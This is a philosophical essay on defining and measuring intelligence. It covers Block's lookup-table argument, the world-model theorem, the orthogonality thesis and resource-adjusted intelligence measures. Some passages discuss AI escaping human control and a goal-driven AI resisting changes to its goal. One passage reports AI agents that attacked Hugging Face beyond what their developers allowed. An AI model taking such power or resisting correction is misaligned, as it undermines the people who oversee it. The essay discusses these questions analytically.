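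Someone might object that on this reasoning, any program's intelligence belongs to its programmers. Block replied that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would come up with things that nobody had put there. If the table machine makes a clever pun, by contrast, one of its programmers had already thought of that pun. Block compared the table machine to a man called Jones who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

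Block also denied that he was demanding human-like thinking. He imagined Martians who traded with us, wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed. If psychologists then found that the Martians' minds worked quite differently from ours, he argued, it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent. His argument rules out only one of the many ways of producing behaviour.

Definitions of intelligence by success have the same difficulty as the view Block attacked, because a lookup table could meet them. An agent with a table of AIXI's moves would get almost the highest score on Legg and Hutter's measure. Kosoy's measure doesn't distinguish a table from an agent that thinks either, since it scores a policy regardless of what carries it out. McCarthy's phrase "the computational part" doesn't clearly exclude tables, because looking something up is also computation.

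### Does the argument survive limited memory?

Block answered the objection that nobody could build the machine by arguing that it only has to be logically possible. A definition is supposed to hold in every conceivable case, so one conceivable counterexample refutes it, just as a definition of life fails if it counts paper clips as alive.

Defenders of a behavioural definition could add the condition that the system must reply sensibly without needing resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block thought that this conceded his point, because it is a condition on what happens inside the system. He also objected that if the system only has to postpone the exponential growth, some version of his machine might do so for long enough to pass, and if it has to avoid the growth altogether, people may not qualify, since our own minds may only postpone it. He gave a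 further example that needs no such growth, a computer that mimics you by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body. This seems a weaker counterexample than the table, because a computer that reproduces every event in your brain also reproduces whatever your thinking consists of, and it is far from obvious that nothing in it is intelligent.

Shieber accepts Block's logical point but shows that the table would be too large to exist for all but very short conversations. By one physical estimate, the universe can hold about 10^120 bits of information, which Shieber generously raises to 10^200. A table of that size would cover conversations of about 670 bits, because each further bit of conversation doubles the number of entries. At about one bit per letter of English, that is about 140 words, or less than a minute of talk. No machine that fits in the universe could get through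 a longer conversation by memory alone if the judge were free to say anything. The 20-turn example falls within even the smaller limit, but only because it restricts the judge to 1,000 possible messages per turn. It would reach 10^120 entries at turn 40.

Testers must still show that a machine could have handled conversations that nobody tried. Shieber treats this as a sampling problem. If a tester draws 1,000 conversations at random from all the possible ones and the machine does well in three-quarters of them, the chance that it would do well in fewer than half of the whole set is about 1 in 10^27. But real testers ask the sort of thing people usually ask instead of drawing at random, so a developer who can guess those questions needs a much smaller table of stored answers. GPT-4's memorized answers to a standard set of questions were a small table of this kind.

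McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that the table would be unintelligent even if it existed. If researchers had a program that modelled a human mind, they could automatically convert it into a table by working out every response in advance, as programmers often do to make software faster. The table would then be an optimized version of the program, with the same intelligence and a shorter lifespan. This weakens Block's confident verdict about the toaster, but thinking is still needed, because in McDermott's example the program does all of it beforehand.

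Block's argument therefore survives as a point about what the word "intelligence" means, but it gives no reason to suspect that an agent that succeeds in a wide range of new situations is a lookup table. Such an agent has to produce good responses using far less storage than a list of them would need. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes how several of John Searle's critics have used this point. They argue that we could explain how a compact program holds a good conversation only by supposing that it contains abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson finds this extremely interesting but declines to conclude that the size of a program determines whether it has a mind. The critics' claim is plausible, but it does not prove that the program must have any particular structure.

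### The world-model theorem

Effective action may require a world model, an internal representation that an agent uses to predict the results of its actions. But in 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so a robot that keeps looking and reacting doesn't need an internal copy. The dispute is harder to follow because, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, people use "world model" for everything from video generators to learned simulators.

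In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) define a world model narrowly, as a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. They prove that anyone who can query a sufficiently capable agent can recover such estimates from its choices alone.

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can see which state it is in, the probabilities never change, and it is always possible to get from any state to any other. The agent's policy involves no randomness. Its goals are sequences of steps, such as "reach the stockroom, then take a box, then eventually reach the till", or a choice between several such sequences. The number of steps in the longest sequence is the goal's depth. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at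 least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. If P is the true probability of some transition and P̂ is the estimate recovered from the agent, then:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

| True probability P | Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 101 | 0.2 | 0.07 |
| 0.7 | 10,001 | 0.2 | 0.007 |
| 0.7 | 101 | 0.9 | 0.20 |
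| 0.001 | 101 | 0.2 | 0.005 |

The error shrinks as the goals get deeper. Even an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate model if that rate doesn't rise on deep enough goals. Rare events are an exception. In the last row, the possible error is five times the probability itself, so an agent can do well by this standard and know almost nothing about them.

The proof turns the agent's choices into bets. Suppose a supplier delivers on time with probability 0.7, and a tester wants to recover that number from the shop agent's behaviour. The tester gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. The agent can press a red button and then have at most r of its next ten orders arrive on time, or press a blue button and then have more than r arrive on time. The buttons only commit the agent to one side. The tester repeats the offer for each value of r.

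When r is 6, "more than 6" has a probability of 0.65, so a perfect agent presses blue. When r is 7, "at most 7" has a probability of 0.62, so it presses red. The switch shows that the supplier's median number of punctual deliveries is seven, so the probability that any one delivery is punctual lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. More orders would narrow this range. A less competent agent's choices give a less precise estimate. An agent that only has to do half as well as possible can bet wrongly when r is 6 or 7, because the better bet is less than twice as likely to win as the worse one, but it must still bet correctly when r is 5 or 8.

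The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only one-step goals. Suppose an agent has to choose between two suppliers to get today's order delivered tomorrow. It only needs to know which one is more reliable. It will make the same choice whether their chances of delivering are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1, so its choices don't reveal the numbers. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover even a rough estimate of any single probability from an agent that is perfect at goals of this kind. Goals with more steps require the agent to compare a supplier's reliability with a fixed number, such as six out of ten, so knowing which supplier is more reliable is no longer enough.

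They also tried the method on agents that break the theorem's assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, they trained agents that did well on average but failed completely at some goals. The recovered models were still fairly accurate, and the average error fell with depth at about the rate the theorem would suggest.

### What the theorem leaves open

The exceptions in that experiment matter because real agents always have them. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect agent that chooses its actions using only its goal and present state can't keep to any fixed failure rate on every goal if there is no limit on how deep goals can be. They propose certifying an agent's knowledge piece by piece, focusing on the steps success depends on, such as logging in or submitting an order form. Their procedure needs the true probability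 of a step as an input, so it can only check whether an agent knows something the tester has already measured.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the original restrictions. The theorem still holds for agents that act partly at random, provided the failure rate is below one half. An agent that tossed a coin for every bet would do at least half as well as possible and reveal nothing. The theorem also holds when the agent can't see which state it is in. Cifuentes explains that the goals concern what actually happens in the world, so an agent can meet one without finding out. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, an agent that saw nothing useful would not need a model of the world. The result might also fail if goals had to be met quickly.

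The least realistic assumption is probably that the agent can always get back to where it was. A shop that has gone bankrupt, for example, can't place ten more orders to see how many arrive. The proof depends on the agent repeating a step as often as necessary, but much of what a real agent needs to know is about things it can do only once.

Within its assumptions, the theorem is a good argument against hoping to build a general agent without learning how the world works. But it is about the information in an agent's policy, not the process that produces its actions. A table that listed a good action for every goal and every history would also satisfy the theorem, and the tester could recover the supplier's reliability from the table in the same way. The theorem therefore doesn't answer Block's objection. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the model exists, not that the agent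 uses it to plan.

Getting from information to structure also requires a limit on memory. *what environment properties select agents for world modeling*, a post on LessWrong, argues that machine-learning models can't store enough pairs of situations and responses to cover every case, so shallow pattern-matching stops working in varied enough settings. Together with the theorem, this makes it likely that a compact and widely capable agent contains something that functions as a world model. Researchers have found one directly in some systems, by training simple programs to read the positions of the pieces in a board game from the internal activity of a network that had learned to play it.

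The agent need not be human-like. The recovered model is a list of probabilities, and an agent could hold the same information in a neural network, a set of equations or a shopkeeper's hunches about suppliers. If a person and a machine had exactly the same policy, the tester would recover the same model from both, however differently they thought.

### Judging one's own goals

In the theorem, the tester supplies the goals and the agent pursues whatever it is given. Bostrom argued more generally in *The Superintelligent Will* that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be. This orthogonality thesis depends on his definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. By that definition, an agent that wants only to make paperclips can be as intelligent as one that wants to cure diseases.

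Ma and Narayanan similarly hold that an uncaring program that only does what it is told could be intelligent if it achieves its goals effectively. They regard emotion, consciousness and the ability to set new goals for oneself as human traits.

An effective agent does have to make some judgements about goals. It has to drop a subgoal that no longer helps, such as winning back a customer who has moved abroad. If its owner tells it to clear the umbrellas by Friday, it has to work out whether giving them away would count. Its preferences also have to be consistent. Suppose the shop agent pays a fee to switch from supplier A to B because it prefers B, then pays to switch to C, and then pays to return to A. Yudkowsky calls circling like this stupid, unless the agent values the stages along the way. A commenter on *Optimization* pointed out that some apparent circles are sensible, since a prisoner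 offered food, water or a book every few hours won't choose the same thing each time. All these judgements serve goals the agent already has, so they fall within Bostrom's definition.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think that intelligence, at least in one important argument, involves more than skill at finding means. *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022) examines the argument that superintelligent AI threatens human existence. Its premises, as they reconstruct it, are that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. They argue that the first premise relies on general intelligence, the broad kind that people have and machines might exceed, while the orthogonality thesis relies on instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at finding means.

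The difference matters because people can ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. If "intelligence" means the general kind in both premises, Müller and Cannon see no reason why a superintelligent agent would stick to a pointless goal. If it means the instrumental kind in both, they see no reason why AI would escape our control. They accept that instrumental AI could do great damage if people design or use it badly.

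One reply is that "general" covers both a wide range of means and the ability to evaluate ends, and that escaping human control takes only the first. An agent with a fixed goal can still reason about physics, finance and the people who might switch it off. Someone who finds such an agent too mechanical to count as intelligent may be right about the word, but that doesn't make the agent less dangerous. As Yudkowsky put it, "you are still dead" if such an AI wipes out humanity.

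Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, replied to Müller and Cannon that an agent can think about its goals without giving them up. It needs a standard for judging any proposed change, and that standard is its current final goal. An AI that wants paperclips could study ethics, understand why people find its goal absurd, and conclude that changing the goal would lead to fewer paperclips. Omohundro's chess-playing robot resisted changes to its goal for the same reason.

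People seem to change their deepest goals by thinking about them, as when a banker decides that money isn't worth the hours. But the banker already cared about family and health, and used those goals to judge the pursuit of money. An AI with a similar mix of goals might change in the same way, and the result would depend on which goals it had. This is a reason to doubt any confident prediction that a capable AI will keep the goal it started with, but it is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible.

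A stronger objection would be that moral truths exist and that anyone who fully understands them is moved to act on them. A sufficiently intelligent agent would then tend to become good. Bostrom answers that even if this is true of agents that reason and feel motivation as we do, someone could build a system that predicts and plans extremely well but lacks the link between moral belief and action. Such a system seems coherent. For example, a shop agent could work out that overcharging a confused customer is wrong, correctly predict the customer's reaction, and overcharge them anyway.

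Someone can still insist that an agent isn't generally intelligent unless it can judge its final goals. They would then need a standard for good goals, which no measure of effectiveness provides. By their definition, a swindler who became honest might count as more intelligent without getting better at anything.

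## How much of an agent's success is due to its intelligence?

An agent can become much better at achieving its goals without becoming more intelligent. Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example in *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”*. He considers Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and imagines that Bill Gates gives him ten billion dollars. The money would let him achieve far more in many environments, but he doubts that anyone would say he had become more intelligent.

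McCarthy's phrase "the computational part" excludes the contribution of money, but doesn't specify how to separate it from that of intelligence. Inferring intelligence from results requires working out how much a less intelligent agent with the same money would have achieved.

### Dividing by resources

Muehlhauser divides an agent's optimization power by the resources it used. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) argues that if two agents are equally able to get what they want, but one needs far more resources to do it, the one that uses less seems to be acting more intelligently.

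The idea comes from a post Yudkowsky published on 28 October 2008. According to the summary in *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, he offered two possible divisors, the resources an agent needs or the amount of optimization already put into the agent. The second resembles Chollet's division by priors, since it lowers an agent's score for work its designers did.

Dividing achievement by resources used stops the gift from counting as pure gain, but the two may not rise at the same rate. Suppose the ten billion dollars let Muehlhauser achieve a hundred times as much, and he spends a hundred thousand times as much as before to do it. His score falls by a factor of a thousand, though he is no less intelligent. Because only resources used are supposed to count, he keeps his old score when he solves a five-dollar problem for five dollars, but his score can still fall when he solves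 the expensive problems he wanted the money for.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers raised the same problem for AI. Suppose developers can double a system's optimization power only by tripling its resources. If they do this ten times, the system has 1,024 times its original power and uses 59,049 times the resources. Its "intelligence", measured as power divided by resources, has dropped to 1.7 per cent of what it was, even though the system might now be able to outmanoeuvre any government.

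A footnote in MIRI's essay mentions the alternative of testing agents on a standard set of goals and environments and subtracting a penalty for the resources they use. The set could favour what people care about, such as science over abstract painting, and our solar system over the inside of a black hole. Someone would still have to decide how large the penalty should be.

### Hanson's production function

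Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky that dividing by resources "makes little sense" and suggested using a production function from economics, which gives a system's output on a task as a function of all its inputs and features. For the shop agent, the output might be monthly profit, and the inputs would include the quality of its decisions, its money, its van and its street. You can ask how much the output changes when one input changes and the rest stay fixed. An extra £1,000 of stock might add £300 a month to one agent's profit and £50 to another's. Hanson admitted that it would be hard to group so many inputs sensibly and to say which of them amount to intelligence.

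Yudkowsky replied the next day in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* and conceded most of the argument. He imagined one mind that achieves 40 bits of optimization with a trillion computing operations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Dividing bits by operations rates them equal, but he thought the second was probably much better designed. His view is supported by the fact that a target of 80 bits is about a trillion times smaller than one of 40. A system guessing at random would need about a trillion times as many guesses to hit it, while the second mind needed only twice as many operations.

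He wasn't satisfied with Hanson's version either. A rate of change also divides a little extra output by a little extra input, so both must come in interchangeable units. Computing time does, but the products of thought mostly don't, because a second copy of an essay is worth almost nothing to someone who has the first. Economists get round this by using market prices, but prices depend on the traders' judgement, so you can't use them to measure the intelligence of the traders or of a whole economy.

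The same difficulty arises inside an agent. If it treats one unit of memory as worth two units of processing, an observer can't tell whether memory is that valuable or the agent is bad at using its processors.

Yudkowsky ended up with only a partial ordering, in which one agent ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs of agents can't be ranked. Neither he nor Hanson produced a formula for intelligence, but Hanson's proposal seems the better starting point because it allows the value of a good mind to depend on the resources available to it.

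A commenter on Yudkowsky's post wanted the definition of intelligence to include how a mind's performance depends on its resources. The commenter asked whether a person with ten times as much memory would think any better or just be overwhelmed, and suggested that a mind able to exploit extra resources might count as superior to one that does better at a particular resource level but doesn't improve with more.

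The effect of faster thinking on an agent's success depends on which output you measure. *Just what is intelligence anyhow* (2022) reprints a thought experiment that illustrates this, in which the computer scientist Ernest Davis imagines a mediocre scientist from 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and Darwinian evolution, sped up by a factor of 1,000. Davis's intuition is that the scientist would produce thousands of mediocre papers and no great breakthroughs. His output would therefore grow almost in proportion to his speed if it were measured by the number of papers.

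### Patel's argument about Stalin

Money is only one of the things that help people get their way. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recalls that when someone asked him what intelligence is, he answered, much as Legg and Hutter would, that it is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The person then asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel grants that these leaders are competent and clever, but when people imagine superintelligence they don't imagine more of the same. He concluded that he had defined intelligence as power, and that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

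If we define intelligence more narrowly, for example as skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people don't have the most of it. Patel remarks that physicists don't run the world, and he suspects that extreme power may correlate even less with this kind of intelligence than with height, though he gives no figures.

His explanation is that games such as Go and Diplomacy have misled us by isolating and rewarding strategic reasoning. Outside games, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government he heads as legitimate.

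Patel thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. Citing the economist Garett Jones, he writes that IQ correlates only modestly with income among individuals but strongly with success among nations, because more intelligent societies save more and cooperate better. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, yet having many people like him helped Britain build a global empire.

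Patel applies this to AI. Companies are making models smarter by training them on valuable tasks such as coding, which he thinks isn't strongly connected to gaining power. He accepts that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives, but he expects automated firms to beat everyone else through ordinary commercial competition, rather than a single AI outthinking everyone.

### Capability and power

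Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had made a similar distinction a year earlier, in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They define capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and power as the ability to modify the environment. Capability is a property of the AI system, but its power depends on the setting in which people choose to place it.

One example is the description of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Part of it covers capabilities, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing very good novels. Another part covers what the system is allowed to do, such as act on the internet, order materials, and give directions to people. A developer could build a system with those capabilities and withhold all of those permissions.

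Kapoor and Narayanan use the distinction to argue against definitions based on economic production. Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets AI systems run large experiments on people, which they think it shouldn't and won't do. An AI could therefore fail to do the researcher's job no matter how capable it was. In their view, it would be "a category error" to test an AI alone in a laboratory to see whether it outperforms people at their jobs.

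Kapoor and Narayanan's distinction between capability and power is useful, and it resembles the one between an agent and its position, which empowerment and POWER measure. It is less clear that people can keep capability and power separate indefinitely. Kapoor and Narayanan expect business incentives, backed by regulation where necessary, to keep AI under human oversight at any level of capability. But owners have a reason to give more authority to an agent that does well, so more capable agents tend to gain more power. A capable agent may also take power that nobody gave it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for instance, went beyond what their developers had chosen to allow.

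### Is Stalin a counterexample?

The argument about Stalin works against the informal definition but not against Legg and Hutter's formula. The formula scores a policy, or way of choosing actions, by how well it does in every computable environment, and an agent brings nothing else to each environment. Ten billion dollars is part of one environment, so receiving it doesn't change a person's policy or help them in the coin-guessing game. Stalin's secret police and Trump's office are likewise features of a particular place and time.

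The phrase "achieve goals in a wide range of environments" doesn't by itself separate an agent's intelligence from its possessions. A billion dollars would have helped almost anyone, in almost any job or country, for most of the twentieth century, and many people would call that a wide range. Knowing when every American president was born would help in far fewer situations, though people usually count general knowledge as part of intelligence. The phrase therefore needs the formula's explicit assumption that possessions belong to the environment.

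The formula doesn't help us judge Stalin's intelligence from his career alone. He succeeded in one world, from one sequence of positions, and nobody can rerun the Russian Revolution with him as a minor clerk. He was born a shoemaker's son and acquired his authority rather than inheriting it, which is some evidence of ability. But many ambitious people competed for power in the same years, and a few accidents might have put one of them in power instead.

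Intelligence can strongly influence power even if the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, because other traits matter too, such as charisma, appetite for risk and the desire for power. Patel's point about physicists is therefore weaker than it looks. Suppose power depended equally on intelligence and three other traits, all varying independently. Someone who was one in a million for power would then, on average, be only about one in a hundred for intelligence. In a country of 100 million people, nearly 900,000 would be more intelligent than that, and few of them would be in positions of power, even though intelligence matters as much as any other trait in this example.

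Comparisons among people also cover a narrow range of intelligence. Yudkowsky made this point in 2008 about attempts to put a market value on IQ, asking how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run their hedge fund. The difference in intelligence between two politicians may matter much less than the difference in their support, but the difference between a politician and a chimpanzee is large enough to decide the outcome. Data on human leaders can't show whether the gap between a very capable AI and a person would be more like the gap between two politicians or the gap between a politician and a chimpanzee.

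A reader of Patel's essay replied that people need leaders with authority to bring them together because planning, social skill and physical control usually belong to different people. An AI might combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and anyone with enough computing power could run thousands of nearly identical copies that pursued the same goals. Together, the copies could acquire the means they lacked at the start.

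This is a good reason not to be reassured by Trevithick's poverty, since it describes the kind of collective intelligence that Patel himself thinks wins. But it holds only if the copies cooperate well, which present agents mostly don't. The reader also says that it depends on people creating such systems and giving them the opportunity, and Kapoor and Narayanan would say that people can control exactly that.

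### Why there is no single correct split

Even with perfect information about an agent and its resources, it may be impossible to say how much each contributed to its success. Suppose a weak agent and a strong one each run a shop, first with few resources and then with many. The profit figures are invented and are in thousands of pounds.

| | Few resources | Many resources | Gain from more resources |
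|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent | 10 | 100 | 90 |
| Strong agent | 20 | 400 | 380 |
| **Gain from the better agent** | **10** | **300** | |

Going from the weak agent with few resources to the strong agent with many improves the result by 390. If you change the agent first, the stronger agent adds 10 and the extra resources add the other 380. If you increase the resources first, they add 90 and the stronger agent adds the other 300. The agent's share of the improvement is therefore 3 per cent or 77 per cent, depending only on the order.

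The Shapley value is a common way to settle such cases. The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members. Each member gets the average of what it adds across every possible order of joining the group. Here the agent gets (10 + 300)/2, or 155, and the resources get (90 + 380)/2, or 235, for a total of 390.

The better agent would add 10 of the 390 without the extra resources, the resources would add 90 without the better agent, and the remaining 290 appears only when both are present. By averaging, the Shapley value gives each side 145 of that 290. An equal split is a reasonable way for two business partners to share a profit, because it treats them alike, but no fact about the shop makes half the right fraction. A correct split exists only if the agent adds the same amount at every level of resources, as it would if the strong agent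 had made 110 with many resources and so added 10 either way.

The Shapley value also depends on how you list the contributors. Suppose the extra resources consist of money and a van, and either is useless without the other. If you count them as two contributors instead of one, the agent's share falls from 155 to about 107, and money and the van get about 142 each, even though the shop, the agents and the profits haven't changed.

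Ratios work better than differences in some cases. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* uses a standard economic formula, the Cobb–Douglas function, in which output depends on software S and hardware H:

X = S^α × H^β

The exponents α and β set how strongly software and hardware affect output. In this formula, a given improvement in software multiplies output by the same factor on any hardware, so you could say that one agent is twice as good as another without mentioning resources. The invented shop doesn't fit the formula, because the strong agent makes twice as much as the weak one with few resources and four times as much with many.

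Yudkowsky's division does worse. If the large budget is fifty times the small one, the strong agent scores 20 with the small budget and 8 with the large one, while the weak agent scores 10 with the small budget. The strong agent with the large budget then looks less intelligent than the weak agent with the small one.

His partial ordering still holds, since the strong agent beats the weak one at both levels. But a third agent might make 30 with few resources and 60 with many, which would make it the best of the three in a poor shop and the worst in a rich one. An owner with a small budget would know to hire it, but no method of dividing up the profits can show whether it is more intelligent than the others.

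### Resources that the agent earned

Treating resources as separate from intelligence can also deny an agent credit it deserves. Suppose two agents start with £1,000 each and reinvest everything. One earns 20 per cent a year and the other 30 per cent. After 20 years they have about £38,300 and £190,000. In the following year the poorer agent makes about £7,700 and the richer one about £57,000, a gap of about £49,300.

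In the small shop, the better agent would at that point make only £3,800 more than its rival would. In the large shop, it would make £19,000 more. By either figure, most of the gap is due to wealth. But the agents started with equal wealth, so their decisions caused the whole difference in wealth.

In the Cobb–Douglas model of an AI that invests in itself, the system devotes part of its effort to improving its software and the rest to earning hardware, and both make it more productive in the next round. If the model's exponents, α and β, add up to less than 1, output grows polynomially. If they add up to exactly 1, it grows exponentially. If they exceed 1, it becomes infinite in a finite time, which is impossible for a real system but indicates extremely rapid growth. A small early advantage in software could therefore lead to a large advantage in hardware, and someone who observed the system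 only later might wrongly attribute its success to wealth alone.

The answer depends on what we want to know. We can treat the wealth as given when predicting next year's profit after a change of manager, but to judge the manager's record we have to go back to the day when both agents had £1,000.

### What counts as part of the agent

Any split requires a boundary between the agent and its resources, and some things are hard to place on either side. One of Yudkowsky's commenters imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot can now achieve more than Einstein, and the advantage is a piece of knowledge rather than strength or status. On Legg and Hutter's account, the password belongs to the agent, because a policy includes whatever the agent knows. But it would barely change the agent's score, because it is useful in so few environments.

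It is harder to decide whether computing power should count against an agent. A larger brain makes a person more capable than a dog, and nobody considers the person less intelligent for using it. Yet Yudkowsky's division counts every operation an AI performs as a resource used. Some of his readers proposed separating internal resources, which affect only how an agent chooses, from external ones, which affect what its choices can bring about. On their view, intelligence is the optimization power an agent has when its available actions are held constant. For example, bribing the examiner may let you solve a puzzle in one move, but it doesn't make you more intelligent than a person who can't afford the bribe.

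This seems to be the best reading of McCarthy's "computational part", and it agrees with Legg and Hutter's view that a machine doesn't become less intelligent because it needs a powerful computer. It also means Davis's scientist becomes somewhat more intelligent when sped up, at least at tasks with a deadline. The line is still not sharp. An AI that rents extra computing power with its earnings has turned an external resource into an internal one. If it runs a thousand copies of itself, it is unclear whether they are one large agent or a thousand small ones.

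### Swapping agents and swapping budgets

An evaluator can't find the correct split between intelligence and circumstances, but can gather more evidence of how different agents do in different positions. One way is to put several agents in the same position, with the same money, tools, information and time. IQ tests do this roughly, by giving everyone the same questions and time limit and not allowing calculators. Vending-Bench does it for AI agents running a business. They all start with $500, so differences in starting money can't explain differences in their scores.

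The starting position must allow agents' results to differ. Every shop agent fails if it has no money, and nearly every one succeeds if it has a monopoly on umbrellas in a wet city. Vending-Bench uses only one starting balance, which gives one column of the table, so it doesn't show whether the models would finish in the same order with $50 or $50,000. In the invented example above, the third agent's rank depended on the starting balance.

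The other way is to keep the agent the same and change its budget, tools or harness. Legg and Veness did this on a small scale by giving MC-AIXI more planning per move, and its score rose consistently. GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that a harness can matter as much as a new model. Kapoor and Narayanan's description of capability as intrinsic to an AI system is therefore hard to accept unless the system includes its harness.

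Testing two factors in combination shows whether they interact. Astra's score depended heavily on the reasoning-length setting in the standard harness, but hardly at all in the harness with OpenAI's memory features. Better memory made extra reasoning less valuable, whereas in the invented shop a better agent made resources more valuable. The value of extra reasoning may only have been harder to see, because scores with the memory features were already close to the maximum. An evaluator who had tried only one harness would have badly misjudged the value of longer reasoning in the other.

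Swapping agents in the same harness is not always a fair comparison, because a harness built around one model may suit it better than others. An evaluator could test each model in both a common harness and the best one its developers can provide, and report the two results separately. The common harness shows how well the models use the same tools, and the developers' own harnesses are closer to what a customer would buy.

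## Is effectiveness one quantity or several?

Changing the harness, the budget or the set of tasks can change which of two agents does better. If agents that were good at one task were nearly always good at the others, effectiveness would behave like a single quantity, and agents would rank in the same order on almost any set of tasks. If their strengths differ, the order depends on the choice of tasks.

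### Why every ranking assumes a weighting

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that no method does better than any other when performance is averaged evenly over all possible problems, a result known as the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose the shop agent has to predict tomorrow's weather from the last two days' weather. Three days of wet or dry weather can go eight ways. Two of those begin with two wet days, and one of these ends wet and the other dry. If all eight count equally, an agent that expects the weather to continue will be right half the time, as will one that expects it to change and one that tosses a coin.

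Hibbard proved in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008) that the same thing can happen to a finite version of Legg and Hutter's measure. His environments are machines with a limited number of internal states. Each action moves the machine to another state and gives a reward. Machines with the same number of states count equally, and no machine can return to a state it has left. Under these conditions, every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. If the only rewards are 0 and 1, a highly capable agent and a random one both score 0.5.

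The proof works by pairing machines. Each machine that gives a reward of 1 for a particular action in a particular state is paired with one that gives 0 there but is otherwise identical. Both are in the set. An agent can reach that state only once, and until then it has seen the same things from both machines, so it behaves the same way in both. If it gets 1 from the first machine, it gets 0 from the second at the same moment. The gains and losses cancel, whatever the agent's policy is.

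Without the ban on returning to a state, an agent could find an action that earned a high reward and repeat it. Hibbard argues that the real universe never returns to exactly the same state, because of the second law of thermodynamics. People can still learn from experience because similar situations usually have similar results, but an average that weights all worlds equally ignores this regularity. For every world in which bread keeps nourishing people, it includes another in which bread starts poisoning them tomorrow.

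Hibbard concluded that a useful measure must weight environments so that the past helps agents predict the future. He suggested writing the environments as numerical programs in an ordinary programming language, since a small change in an action would then usually make only a small change in the result. He also suggested a minimum program length so that no single environment could dominate the score, as one can in Legg and Hutter's measure when the reference machine is badly chosen.

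Any ranking of agents therefore assumes a weighting of problems, even if no one states it. We can easily justify ignoring the worlds with poisonous bread, but tasks in the actual world need weights too, and a shop owner and a hospital manager would choose different ones. They would be certain to rank two agents the same way only if one agent was at least as good as the other at every task the owner or the manager cared about.

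### Generality or speed of adaptation?

Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and colleagues argue, partly from the no-free-lunch theorem, that generality is the wrong aim for AI. They think people seem general only because we don't notice what we can't do. For example, Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but it is not very hard to write a program that beats him easily. They also argue that a system with limited resources does better by concentrating on a few tasks, as AlphaFold did with predicting protein shapes. When one network learns many tasks, they have to share its capacity, so learning one can make it worse at another.

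They would instead measure how quickly a system learns new tasks. This is close to Chollet's criterion, but they reject human performance as the standard and would include useful tasks that no person can do.

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They hold that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

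That is true, but the sliver contains nearly all the problems anyone cares about, and those problems share structure. Arithmetic, for example, helps with bookkeeping, ordering stock and cooking for twenty. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have something in common. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) supports breadth with a theorem in which learning from *n* tasks instead of one shrinks the guaranteed margin of error by a factor of about √*n*, so a hundred tasks would shrink it tenfold. In practice, language models that had only learned to predict ordinary web text overtook specialized programs at many language tasks.

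The no-free-lunch theorem also gives no reason to prefer speed of adaptation. If all sequences of weather count equally, a hundred days of records are as useless as two for predicting the next day, and no agent learns faster than any other. A measure of adaptation therefore needs a weighting of tasks as well. Goldfeder and colleagues limit theirs to tasks that have "utility", but leave the definition of utility to others. Speed of adaptation may still be the better measure for an agent that will face unfamiliar work.

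### Do AI models' scores rise and fall together?

Whether useful tasks have enough in common for a single score is an empirical question. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers usually measure this by finding the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between test-takers. If it captured all of the variation, you could work out a person's score on every test from that one number. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that for people it typically captures 40 to 60 per cent.

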